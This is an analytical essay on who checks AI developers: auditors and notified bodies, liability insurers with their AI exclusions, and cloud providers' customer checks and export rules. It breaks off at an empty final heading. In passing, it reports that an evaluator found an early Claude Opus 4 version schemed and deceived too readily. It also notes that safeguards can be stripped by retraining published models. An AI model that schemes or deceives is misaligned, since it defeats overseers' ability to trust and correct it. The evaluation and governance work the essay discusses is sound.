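The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of certain high-risk AI systems, including some that identify people from their faces, to obtain a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. Makers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's main list may assess themselves.

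The maker usually picks and pays the notified body, but the Act does more to discourage shopping around than the American laws do. The maker must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they have refused. A maker that is refused can still apply elsewhere, but the next body can learn of the refusal and ask why.

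| Law | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | State officials receive a redacted report, but nobody has to repeat the work |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | A state agency can suspend or remove the designation |
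| California AB 1405 | The client | Usually the client, at a reasonable rate | A state agency can investigate complaints and remove the auditor from the register |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Usually the system's maker | The system's maker | The national authority that approved the body |

Under all four laws, the developer still normally chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old pollution audit system. Auditors' reports there became far more honest only when researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. American officials could at least do some of the checking by reading audits closely and investigating suspicious ones, but the laws leave most of that to their discretion.

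Notified bodies do not certify the general-purpose models that frontier developers make. Brundage and colleagues describe a separate European code of practice for those models, under which developers that sign up must obtain independent external evaluations. A developer can be excused from an evaluation if it cannot find qualified evaluators. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

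### The case for the laws, and the objections

The alternative to these audits is mostly to trust developers to assess themselves, and even an imperfect auditor can find something a developer has overlooked. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend on tests companies run themselves or on assessors they select. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that, compared with purely internal reviews, outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise.

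Governments could do the audits themselves, which would end the competition for clients. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could recruit enough specialists or keep up with new models, and they worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They would rather have private auditors under public supervision. Their argument deserves some caution, because several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell audits. But governments do struggle to match private salaries, which makes it hard to recruit specialists.

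Regulation could also help careful auditors stay in business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not. A register helps only if customers can use it to tell the two apart. California's register will show which standards auditors claim to follow, but not how often their past reports proved wrong.

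The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before designating verifiers. It also complained that the bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. A state designation could therefore give weak auditors unearned credibility.

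This is the Alliance's best argument, because it matches what happens when customers value an auditor's approval more than the judgement behind it. But the final law lets the agency set demanding criteria, so the outcome will depend on the criteria it chooses. The Alliance also welcomed the removal of provisions that would have had the state develop minimum standards for AI companies. Those standards might have made it harder for auditors to compete by demanding less.

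The Alliance also fears that the courtroom provision will make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, since companies will buy them to defend themselves. That seems plausible, at least for companies that face many lawsuits. The Alliance would prefer companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which would be cheaper but would not provide an independent check. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which could face audits, and the accounting firm EY, which could sell them.

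The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, is more sympathetic to outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. For instance, a company might use a narrow audit to reassure customers and defend itself in court without changing its product.

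### What has happened so far

A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers had considerable freedom to decide whether it applied to them.

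Few employers seem to have hired auditors, so the low number of audits does not show that the auditors were lenient. Illinois defines frontier developers by computing power and revenue, which should make it harder for companies to decide that the law does not cover them. But a developer has other ways to limit what an auditor examines, especially if it writes the framework.

There is also evidence that evaluators will criticise powerful developers. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed. METR has had a policy of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

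These examples show that a dependent evaluator can still say no and that a developer can let the public hear about it, but they do not show how often this happens. Outsiders cannot count any harsh report that a developer has used its contract to keep private. Developers that publish criticism may also be unusually open to it, so the public cases are probably not typical.

Refusing fees does not remove every conflict either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, for its members' ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. These ties matter, but they are not evidence that any particular evaluation was wrong. In a field this small, people without such ties may also know less about how developers' systems work.

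The Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. They prohibit payment that depends on the result and require evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the same critic argues that the employment rules miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the conditions cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about whether the developer will invite it back.

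Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules in some of these areas. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the developer they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. Firms should keep auditing separate from consulting, and people who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would give every auditor the same basic access and right to report, so that a developer could not pick one that demanded less. A non-profit overseer, following government-approved standards, would hold auditors to account and could withdraw their accreditation.

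They also want the industry to find alternatives to payment by the audited company before the market grows much larger, and they called for progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture suggests that progress has been slow. As a more immediate response to the shortage of experts, they suggest letting someone who has recently left a developer work on its audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while a more independent person leads the audit and signs the report.

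## Judging insurers, who risk their own money

Insurers pay for covered losses themselves, so they have a reason to check their clients even if outsiders never learn how good the checks were.

Insurers usually start screening clients with an application form. The closest established product to AI insurance is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents. The Stimson Center's *Market Incentives* says that applicants typically answer questions about network protection, access controls, backups and staff awareness. The insurer can then demand better controls, raise the price, lower the limit (the most it will pay), exclude some causes of loss, or refuse the client. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) says that insurers also influence clients by advising them on how to prevent losses and by handling claims.

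Insurers sometimes refuse clients. Allianz turned away a financial firm with inadequate network protection, and an airport that let staff log in remotely without a second proof of identity, according to the Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry. But an insurer has more choices than an auditor, because it can keep the client and drop the part of the risk it doesn't want by lowering the coverage limit or adding an exclusion.

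### Can insurers regulate?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can regulate safety, sometimes better than governments do. Once a client has paid its premium, every covered loss the client avoids saves the insurer money. Competition should also help, because an insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

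Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. Car thieves cannot tell which cars have a hidden tracking device, so each device also protects other cars nearby. An owner has little reason to pay for protecting those cars, but an insurer that covers many cars benefits from it. Insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting a device.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also describe a cheap way to discourage clients from lying. An insurer can accept most application forms as true and investigate only the clients who later make a claim. If it finds an important falsehood, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. A developer that exaggerated its safeguards would then lose its cover when it made a claim.

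Other legal scholars reply that most of these tools only counteract a problem that insurance itself creates. People tend to take less care when someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a firm would spend $1 million a year on safety without insurance but only $600,000 with it. If the insurer's conditions raise that spending to $900,000, they have helped, but the firm still spends less on safety than it would have without a policy.

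Insurers can also save money without preventing any harm. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that they may shift losses onto their clients or the victims, and that they have an interest in some risks continuing because their business depends on risk. Whether insurers reduce harm in a particular market depends largely on how much of the harm they pay for and whether they know what would prevent it.

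### Where the discipline fails

Insurers collect premiums long before they pay rare claims. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance each year of producing a $50 million claim, an average cost of $500,000 a year. An insurer that charged only $200,000 a year would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It would look profitable throughout, and the manager who set the price might have left before anyone noticed the mistake.

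The policy limit weakens the incentive further. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the client causes $50 million of harm or $1 billion. It gains nothing from a precaution that would only make the worst disasters smaller, and Illinois's law on frontier developers is mainly about those disasters.

Insurers also buy insurance, from companies called reinsurers. If an insurer passes 80% of its premiums and claims to a reinsurer, it keeps only 20% of the money that careful screening saves, though it may bear the whole cost of the screening. The reinsurer can insist on higher standards, but it usually knows the client only through the insurer.

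The people who bring insurers business may not bear any of the losses. Clients often buy through a broker, whose commission tends to be a percentage of the premium. Woods and Moore point out in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* that this encourages brokers to negotiate for broader cover with fewer security obligations rather than a lower price with more obligations. Some insurers also let outside agencies accept clients on their behalf. If those agencies earn more by selling more policies, the insurer's stake does little to make them careful about which clients they accept.

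### What it costs to waive a control

Suppose an insurer demands controls that would cost a client $200,000 a year, and a rival waives them for an extra $50,000 in annual premium. Switching saves the client $150,000 a year, so the client comes out ahead unless the controls would have prevented at least that much in uninsured losses each year.

Whether the rival has made a good bargain depends on how much the controls would have reduced its claims. If they would have reduced claims by $300,000 a year, the rival loses an average of $250,000 a year by waiving them. A rival that knew this would charge at least $300,000 a year for the waiver, and the client would find it cheaper to install the controls. In this case, price competition between well-informed insurers does no harm.

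Now suppose the controls would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year, but only $40,000 of that would reach the insurer as claims. The rest falls on other people, because it exceeds both the policy limit and what the client could pay, or because the victims cannot prove who was responsible. The rival now makes $10,000 a year from the waiver and the client still saves $150,000, so neither company has miscalculated, but other people bear an extra $360,000 of expected harm.

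A rival that has miscalculated the risk can also win the business and keep it for years. In the first case, the $300,000 might represent a one in ten chance each year of a $3 million claim. The rival would then have a 59% chance of going five years without a claim. During that time it would collect the extra $50,000 a year, and a broker on a 10% commission would earn another $5,000 a year by recommending it.

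A strict insurer could offer a discount instead, but it is often too small to matter. As the Geneva Association notes, saving $10,000 on a policy that pays out at most $100,000 is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

### What happened in cyber insurance

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, call cyber insurance a crucial precedent for AI. They say it encourages firms to improve their security by lowering premiums for those that do and disqualifying those that do not, but its record is weaker than this suggests.

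Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters, the people who decide which clients to accept, at the Lloyd's of London insurance market in about 2019. Insurance was plentiful, and brokers steered applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. Many underwriters wanted insurance to become scarcer so that they could ask tougher questions. An earlier study of filings with American regulators had found that 45% of insurers' pricing formulas did not factor in the client's security.

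Then losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose sharply. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) cites figures showing that the average ransom payment rose from about $84,000 in late 2019 to $220,000 in early 2021. It concludes that most of the market had until then used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to improve clients' practices, and partly blames competition. Leader's Edge (2021) reported that as claims mounted, insurers raised premiums and changed how they assessed clients, and reinsurers became more hesitant. Some insurers left the market.

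Clients say they responded to insurers' demands. The Geneva Association cites a 2024 survey in which 76% of firms said they had invested more in security in order to apply for cover. In another survey, about 96% had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Companies that sell security products ran both surveys, and neither shows whether the insured firms suffered fewer attacks as a result.

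A study by Dingchen Ning, summarised by the Geneva Association, provides better evidence. It used data from one of the largest insurance brokers on American contracts sold between 2019 and 2022. Outside companies had scored applicants' security by scanning their systems, and such scores help predict cyber incidents. Yet in 2021 and 2022, when insurers were supposedly at their strictest, applicants' self-assessments predicted who obtained cover, while the outside scores did not. The scores also had little effect on premiums, and insurers seemed to control their exposure mainly by capping payouts.

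Ning's data came from one broker, and many insurers may not have had access to the outside scores. The study also found no sign that firms became riskier after buying insurance, which suggests moral hazard was not a serious problem. But the study makes it hard to believe that the ransomware losses made insurers precise judges of security. Insurers seem to have raised their prices and demanded more of clients without getting much better at telling safe clients from risky ones.

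Some of that strictness did not last. Higher premiums attracted capital, and by December 2025 the professional liability insurers' association PLUS (2025) was warning that many cyber insurers were loosening their standards and charging less than their own risk estimates justified. Leader's Edge (2026) described insurers competing for market share mainly by covering more. Some offered to restore a policy's limit after a claim had used it up, which one specialist said would have been unthinkable a couple of years earlier. Risk & Insurance's *The Cyber Insurance Conundrum* adds that construction firms with minimal controls against payment fraud may still get policies.

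These warnings come from people in the trade, some of whom would benefit from higher prices, and they do not measure how far standards have fallen. Still, they fit what the underwriters said in 2019. Insurers become stricter after they suffer losses, and competition then gradually loosens their standards.

### Nuclear pools

Federal law requires operators of American nuclear power plants to carry liability insurance, and a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the first layer. The pool's engineers inspect the plants. An operator that dislikes their recommendations cannot switch to a laxer insurer or run a reactor without insurance. If an accident exhausts the first layer, every reactor operator has to contribute to a second, so each has a financial stake in the others' safety.

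In theory, having few insurers can help when one firm's precautions also protect others. *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) shows in a model that a monopoly insurer can bring about the best level of prevention by charging clients different premiums. Because it covers everyone, the monopolist receives the whole benefit of each client's precautions, whereas an insurer with rivals would share that benefit with them.

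The pool does not prove that this works in practice, because government inspectors regulate the same plants and we cannot tell how much of the plants' safety record is due to the insurers. The law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public could still bear the largest losses. A similar pool is easier to imagine for the handful of frontier developers than for many thousands of businesses that use their models.

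### Excluding AI is not refusing the client

Many insurers have been covering AI without deciding to. Older liability policies did not mention AI, so they might pay for losses it caused. Lawyers call this "silent AI". An insurer that never asks how a client uses AI is not screening that use.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) describes three. The broadest changes a business's general liability policy so that it no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. The third applies to injury and damage caused by products or finished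 work.

Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that, by the end of July 2026, insurers' filings with state regulators contained 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The number of insurers involved is smaller, because one insurer can file in dozens of states. In *Viewpoint*, Phillips (2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed such exclusions, but not all have used them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own, according to *The coverage gap* (aicentral).

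It is less clear how far the exclusions have spread beyond general liability. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional and directors' policies, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through professional policies too. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* is therefore too sweeping when it says that professional, cyber and directors' policies have none, though exclusions may still be uncommon there.

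An exclusion has a very different effect from a refusal of cover that the client needs in order to operate.

| What the insurer does | What happens to the AI system | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Covers AI if the client adopts certain controls | It runs with the controls | The insurer, up to the limit |
| Says nothing about AI | It runs, usually unexamined | The insurer or the client, perhaps after a dispute |
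| Excludes AI | It runs | The client, or the victims if the client cannot pay |
| Refuses cover that the client can do without | It probably runs | The client, or the victims if the client cannot pay |
| Refuses cover that the client must have | It stops, unless another insurer accepts the client | Nobody, if it stops |

An exclusion lets the insurer avoid the claims while keeping the client and most of the premium. The insurer therefore doesn't face the choice in the refusal condition between accepting the danger and risking the loss of the business. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Carrier Management that without them insurers might refuse to cover some clients. If he is right, exclusions are replacing some refusals that could have stopped a dangerous deployment.

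A client that has lost its cover might become more careful, since it will have to pay for its own mistakes. But it must first know about the exclusion, and small firms rarely have anyone who reads insurance filings. It must also have enough money for the threat of a lawsuit to matter. Rosanes warns that, under the broadest wording, a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could have a later claim about the job excluded.

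Clients and brokers are pushing back. A lawyer interviewed by Carrier Management thinks aggressive exclusions could make policies harder to sell, and clients may be able to bargain them away. Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, who runs the large broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". A broker has an interest in policies that clients want to buy, but his concern is reasonable, because when AI is part of almost everything a business does, it will often be hard to say whether a loss arose from it. Competition for clients could therefore lead insurers to restore AI cover without checking how their clients use AI.

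### Insurers that audit or monitor

New firms are selling the cover that older policies exclude. The start-up Armilla offers a dedicated AI policy in partnership with Lloyd's, and the reinsurer Munich Re has its own AI products, according to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. S&P Global reported that Testudo, which Lloyd's also backs, insures its clients and helps them reduce their risks. Some insurers use technical tests or certification of a model to decide which clients to cover and on what terms.

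Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block harmful actions, and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would avoid the weakness of the questionnaire, because Harbor would not have to rely only on what clients say about their systems. It would also avoid the problem of agencies selling policies that other companies pay out on. But Harbor had raised only $10 million at the time, which would not cover many large claims. It also has yet to show that clients will stay with an insurer that blocks their agents' actions when a rival would not.

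All these insurers have to work out which precautions matter, and the lessons of cyber insurance may not help them much. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to AI insurers, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), she found that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). A password system, for example, cannot detect that a chatbot has invented a legal case. Her sample contains only incidents that became public, and she has a product to sell, but the result is plausible because most of these failures did not involve a break-in.

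AI errors can also produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a faulty inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. An insurer that covered a thousand businesses using the same model might have much less varied risks than it thought. It can protect itself with low limits, and Kenneally says that limits on specialist AI policies can be low for the risk involved. But low limits give an insurer less reason to screen for large disasters.

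Insurers may also attract riskier clients. In a survey by the Geneva Association, firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, tended to be more interested in insurance. If an insurer cannot identify these firms, it has to charge everyone more, and the safer firms may go without cover.

### What compulsory insurance would change

If the law required AI developers or their business customers to carry liability insurance, a company that no insurer would accept could not operate legally. Contracts can impose a similar requirement, and some firms already buy cyber insurance only because their customers insist on it.

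The best precedent is workers' compensation, the insurance that American states require employers to carry for injuries at work. Insurers adjust an employer's premium to its injury record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this has improved safety, especially at larger firms. But a large employer has enough injuries for an insurer to judge from its record how careful it is. A frontier developer might go decades without a catastrophe whether or not it was careful, so an insurer could learn very little from its record.

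Compulsory insurance would not stop clients from choosing the least demanding insurer, and it could make matters worse by bringing in clients who want only the certificate. The law would need to set minimum controls and forbid insurers from excluding AI from the compulsory policy. MacColl and colleagues proposed something similar for companies that supply the British government, which would have to buy cyber insurance with minimum requirements and a limit reasonable enough for every supplier to get a policy.

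Setting that limit for AI developers would be much harder. A low limit would leave the worst losses uninsured, so the insurer would have no reason to prevent them. If the limit were high, insurers might all refuse to sell the policy, and the requirement would become a ban that nobody had voted for. A state-run insurer could fill the gap, as state funds do for some employers. But if it had to accept every applicant, it could not refuse even the most dangerous developer and would have to rely on its prices and conditions to make that developer more careful.

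## Judging cloud providers, who sell the computing power

A developer can often operate without insurance, but it cannot train or run a model without computers. Large data centres are too expensive for most developers to build, so they rent machines from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in the middle of a job, while a chip seller cannot take back chips it has sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using this power to supervise the development of the most capable models.

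### What the provider can see

A provider knows who pays the bill. Because it charges by the hour for each chip, it also knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and can estimate how much calculation the customer has done. It could hardly overlook a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which Illinois counts a company as a frontier developer. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 29 days, and would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

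The way the chips are connected offers further clues. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think providers could probably learn to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. But without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what a model is learning from or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from reading the customer's data. Providers can ask what a job is for, but they can do little to check the answer.

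A provider can therefore recognise a large training run but cannot tell whether it is dangerous. A weather-forecasting model and a model that could help design a weapon might produce similar bills. The provider can learn more about models that it hosts and offers to its own customers, because it can test those directly.

### Customer checks borrowed from banking

Egan and Heim based their proposal on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. A cloud customer whose project would exceed a set amount of computing would have to identify its directors and owners and explain the project's purpose. The provider would verify the identities, watch for unexpected changes in use, and report customers that matched a government list of warning signs. The government could also order the provider to refuse some customers.

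They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train the largest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of customers would have faced the checks, and the provider could have applied the threshold using its ordinary billing records.

Customers might evade the threshold by dividing their work. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers have tried to avoid the reports by making several smaller ones. A developer could spread 10²⁶ operations evenly over four providers, so that each would see only a quarter of the total. This is difficult for a single training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but much easier for a series of separate jobs. Providers could catch it by comparing records, although Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

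The banking rules also had little effect until American regulators enforced them. Regulators ignored the reporting requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Even a rule that binds every competitor may fail if each expects the others to ignore it.

Heim and colleagues later described four jobs for providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by restricting access. For example, a provider could refuse to run a model that lacked a legally required licence. The provider would only have to check that someone else had judged the model's safety. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that only approved users get enough computing power to train frontier models, so that governments could pause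 development.

A cloud provider can see enough to check whether a developer has a licence, but its screening would then be only as good as the judgement behind that licence. If a lenient auditor had approved the developer, the provider would let it through too.

### What the law requires so far

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks for foreign customers. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify these customers' identities and make sure their foreign resellers kept similar records. Providers would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. (IaaS, or "infrastructure as a service", means rented computing.) In January 2025 President Trump revoked an October 2023 order, one of the two presidential orders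 behind the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

Since then, American policymakers have concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. Export controls restricted the sale of these chips but did not clearly stop Chinese companies from renting them. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access directly. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but has not become law. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's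 version defines cloud services too narrowly.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile used its existing power over chips to issue a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers. Without that duty, sellers would have a reason not to ask, because the licence requirement depends on what they know.

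| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Cloud providers identify foreign customers and report some large AI projects | Never finalised |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the government apply export controls to rented chips | Passed the House; not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026; not law |
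| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese and certain other companies on a large scale | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |

The new rule's threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, added up across linked data centres. About 570 chips would reach it at 21,000 units each, which is one of the cutoffs in a January chip rule in the Federal Register (2026). At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would take roughly ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

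The rule makes customer checks a common minimum standard for data centres that use these chips, so a provider in Malaysia cannot lawfully win Chinese customers by skipping them. Data centres that were already serving such customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. But the test is where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters. An American developer with poor safety controls would pass, while a careful Chinese one would need its provider to obtain a licence. (The licence requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.)

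The European Union's AI Act places its duties mainly on companies that develop, sell or use AI, not on those that rent out computing power. China's Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, requires operators of many online services to verify their users' real identities. This helps the authorities trace a customer but does not show whether the customer's model is safe.

### Frontier developers and their suppliers

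Few companies can supply 100,000 connected chips, so a frontier developer has far fewer providers to choose from than an ordinary cloud customer. It is also a very valuable customer. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion, even if it leaves the machines idle, as Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A later amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus put its total purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

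The Google agreement runs for about seven years, which makes the minimum roughly $17 billion a year. If 30% of that were profit, a year's business would be worth about $5 billion to Google. If refusing to run a model it thought unsafe carried a 10% chance of losing a year of that business, the expected cost of refusing would be about $0.5 billion. With the 2% chance of traceable harm used earlier, Google would refuse only if it stood to lose more than about $26 billion in damages and reputation. Google might well have that much to lose, but few smaller providers would.

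The cost of refusing also depends on how scarce computing power is. In a shortage, a provider can quickly rent the same machines to someone else. If demand falls, it may be left with an expensive data centre that it built for one customer.

Providers also own parts of the developers they would screen. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Zinner reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) that Google bought another $10 billion of non-voting shares in 2026 and that Microsoft is also a shareholder. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

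At the 12% cap, Amazon would lose $12 billion for every $100 billion fall in Anthropic's value. Amazon would therefore lose money if it cut off Anthropic's computing power, but also if an unsafe model caused a scandal. Ownership gives a provider a reason to care about harm that would reduce the developer's value. It gives the provider much less reason to care about harm to other people that nobody would trace to the developer, or about damage from a disaster beyond what the developer could pay for.

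The financing terms are more one-sided, because they reward growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon's further $15 billion becomes available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The providers also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. EconoTimes reported that cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A provider that refused to host a new model could lose some of those sales as well as the rent.

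Long contracts make it harder for either side to leave. According to Zinner, Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A provider could therefore ask more questions about safety with little risk of losing Anthropic as a client. Withholding computing power would be riskier because, unless the contract allowed it, that could itself be a breach and free Anthropic to leave.

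Anthropic's other large supplier, SpaceXAI, has more freedom to refuse it. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power by December 2026, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceXAI also trains its own Grok models, which compete directly with Anthropic's, so it might want to refuse Anthropic for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

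### Smaller jobs and foreign providers

A customer that needs a few hundred chips has many more options. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the Commerce proposal, describes the members of i2Coalition, an industry group, as cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized businesses. Not all of them rent out AI chips, but each additional seller gives a customer another chance of being accepted. By the same arithmetic as before, a customer that tried 20 providers would have an 88% chance of finding a host even if each independently refused nine applicants in ten.

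Some dangerous work needs little computing power. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models could already raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons without a huge training run. Someone can also retrain another company's published model to remove its safeguards, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A computing threshold set for frontier developers would miss both cases. Lowering it enough to catch them would subject thousands of ordinary customers to checks that could not reliably identify the few dangerous ones.

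Refused customers can also go abroad. Heim and colleagues argue that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American authorities are investigating whether it violated export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips, or that an American provider had turned away, could rent from a firm like Megaspeed instead.

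### Customers who were cut off

There appears to be no public case of a cloud provider refusing to serve a frontier developer because its model was unsafe. The closest precedents involve other kinds of customers.

In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. Amazon said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Amazon's decision kept Parler offline for about five weeks, until a much smaller company, SkySilk, agreed to host it. An AI developer that needed 100,000 connected chips would find it much harder to move to a small host.

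In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had found support for parts of the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's data. In September, it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The *Guardian*'s sources said the intelligence unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon. The case suggests that a provider can learn a good deal from billing and account records once it knows what to look for, though in this case journalists told Microsoft where to look.

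In May 2025, American officials asked the chip maker Nvidia, which supplies cloud companies, for its records of sales to Megaspeed, ABC News reported. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Refusing a customer may therefore do little to protect a supplier's leadership from questions about earlier dealings.

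All three refusals followed outside pressure or a public event, not a routine check at sign-up. These cases are not a fair sample, because a provider that rejects a suspicious application has no reason to announce it. But they suggest that the provider's reputational value (V in the refusal condition) affects its decision most when outsiders are already paying attention.

### Privacy and power over rivals

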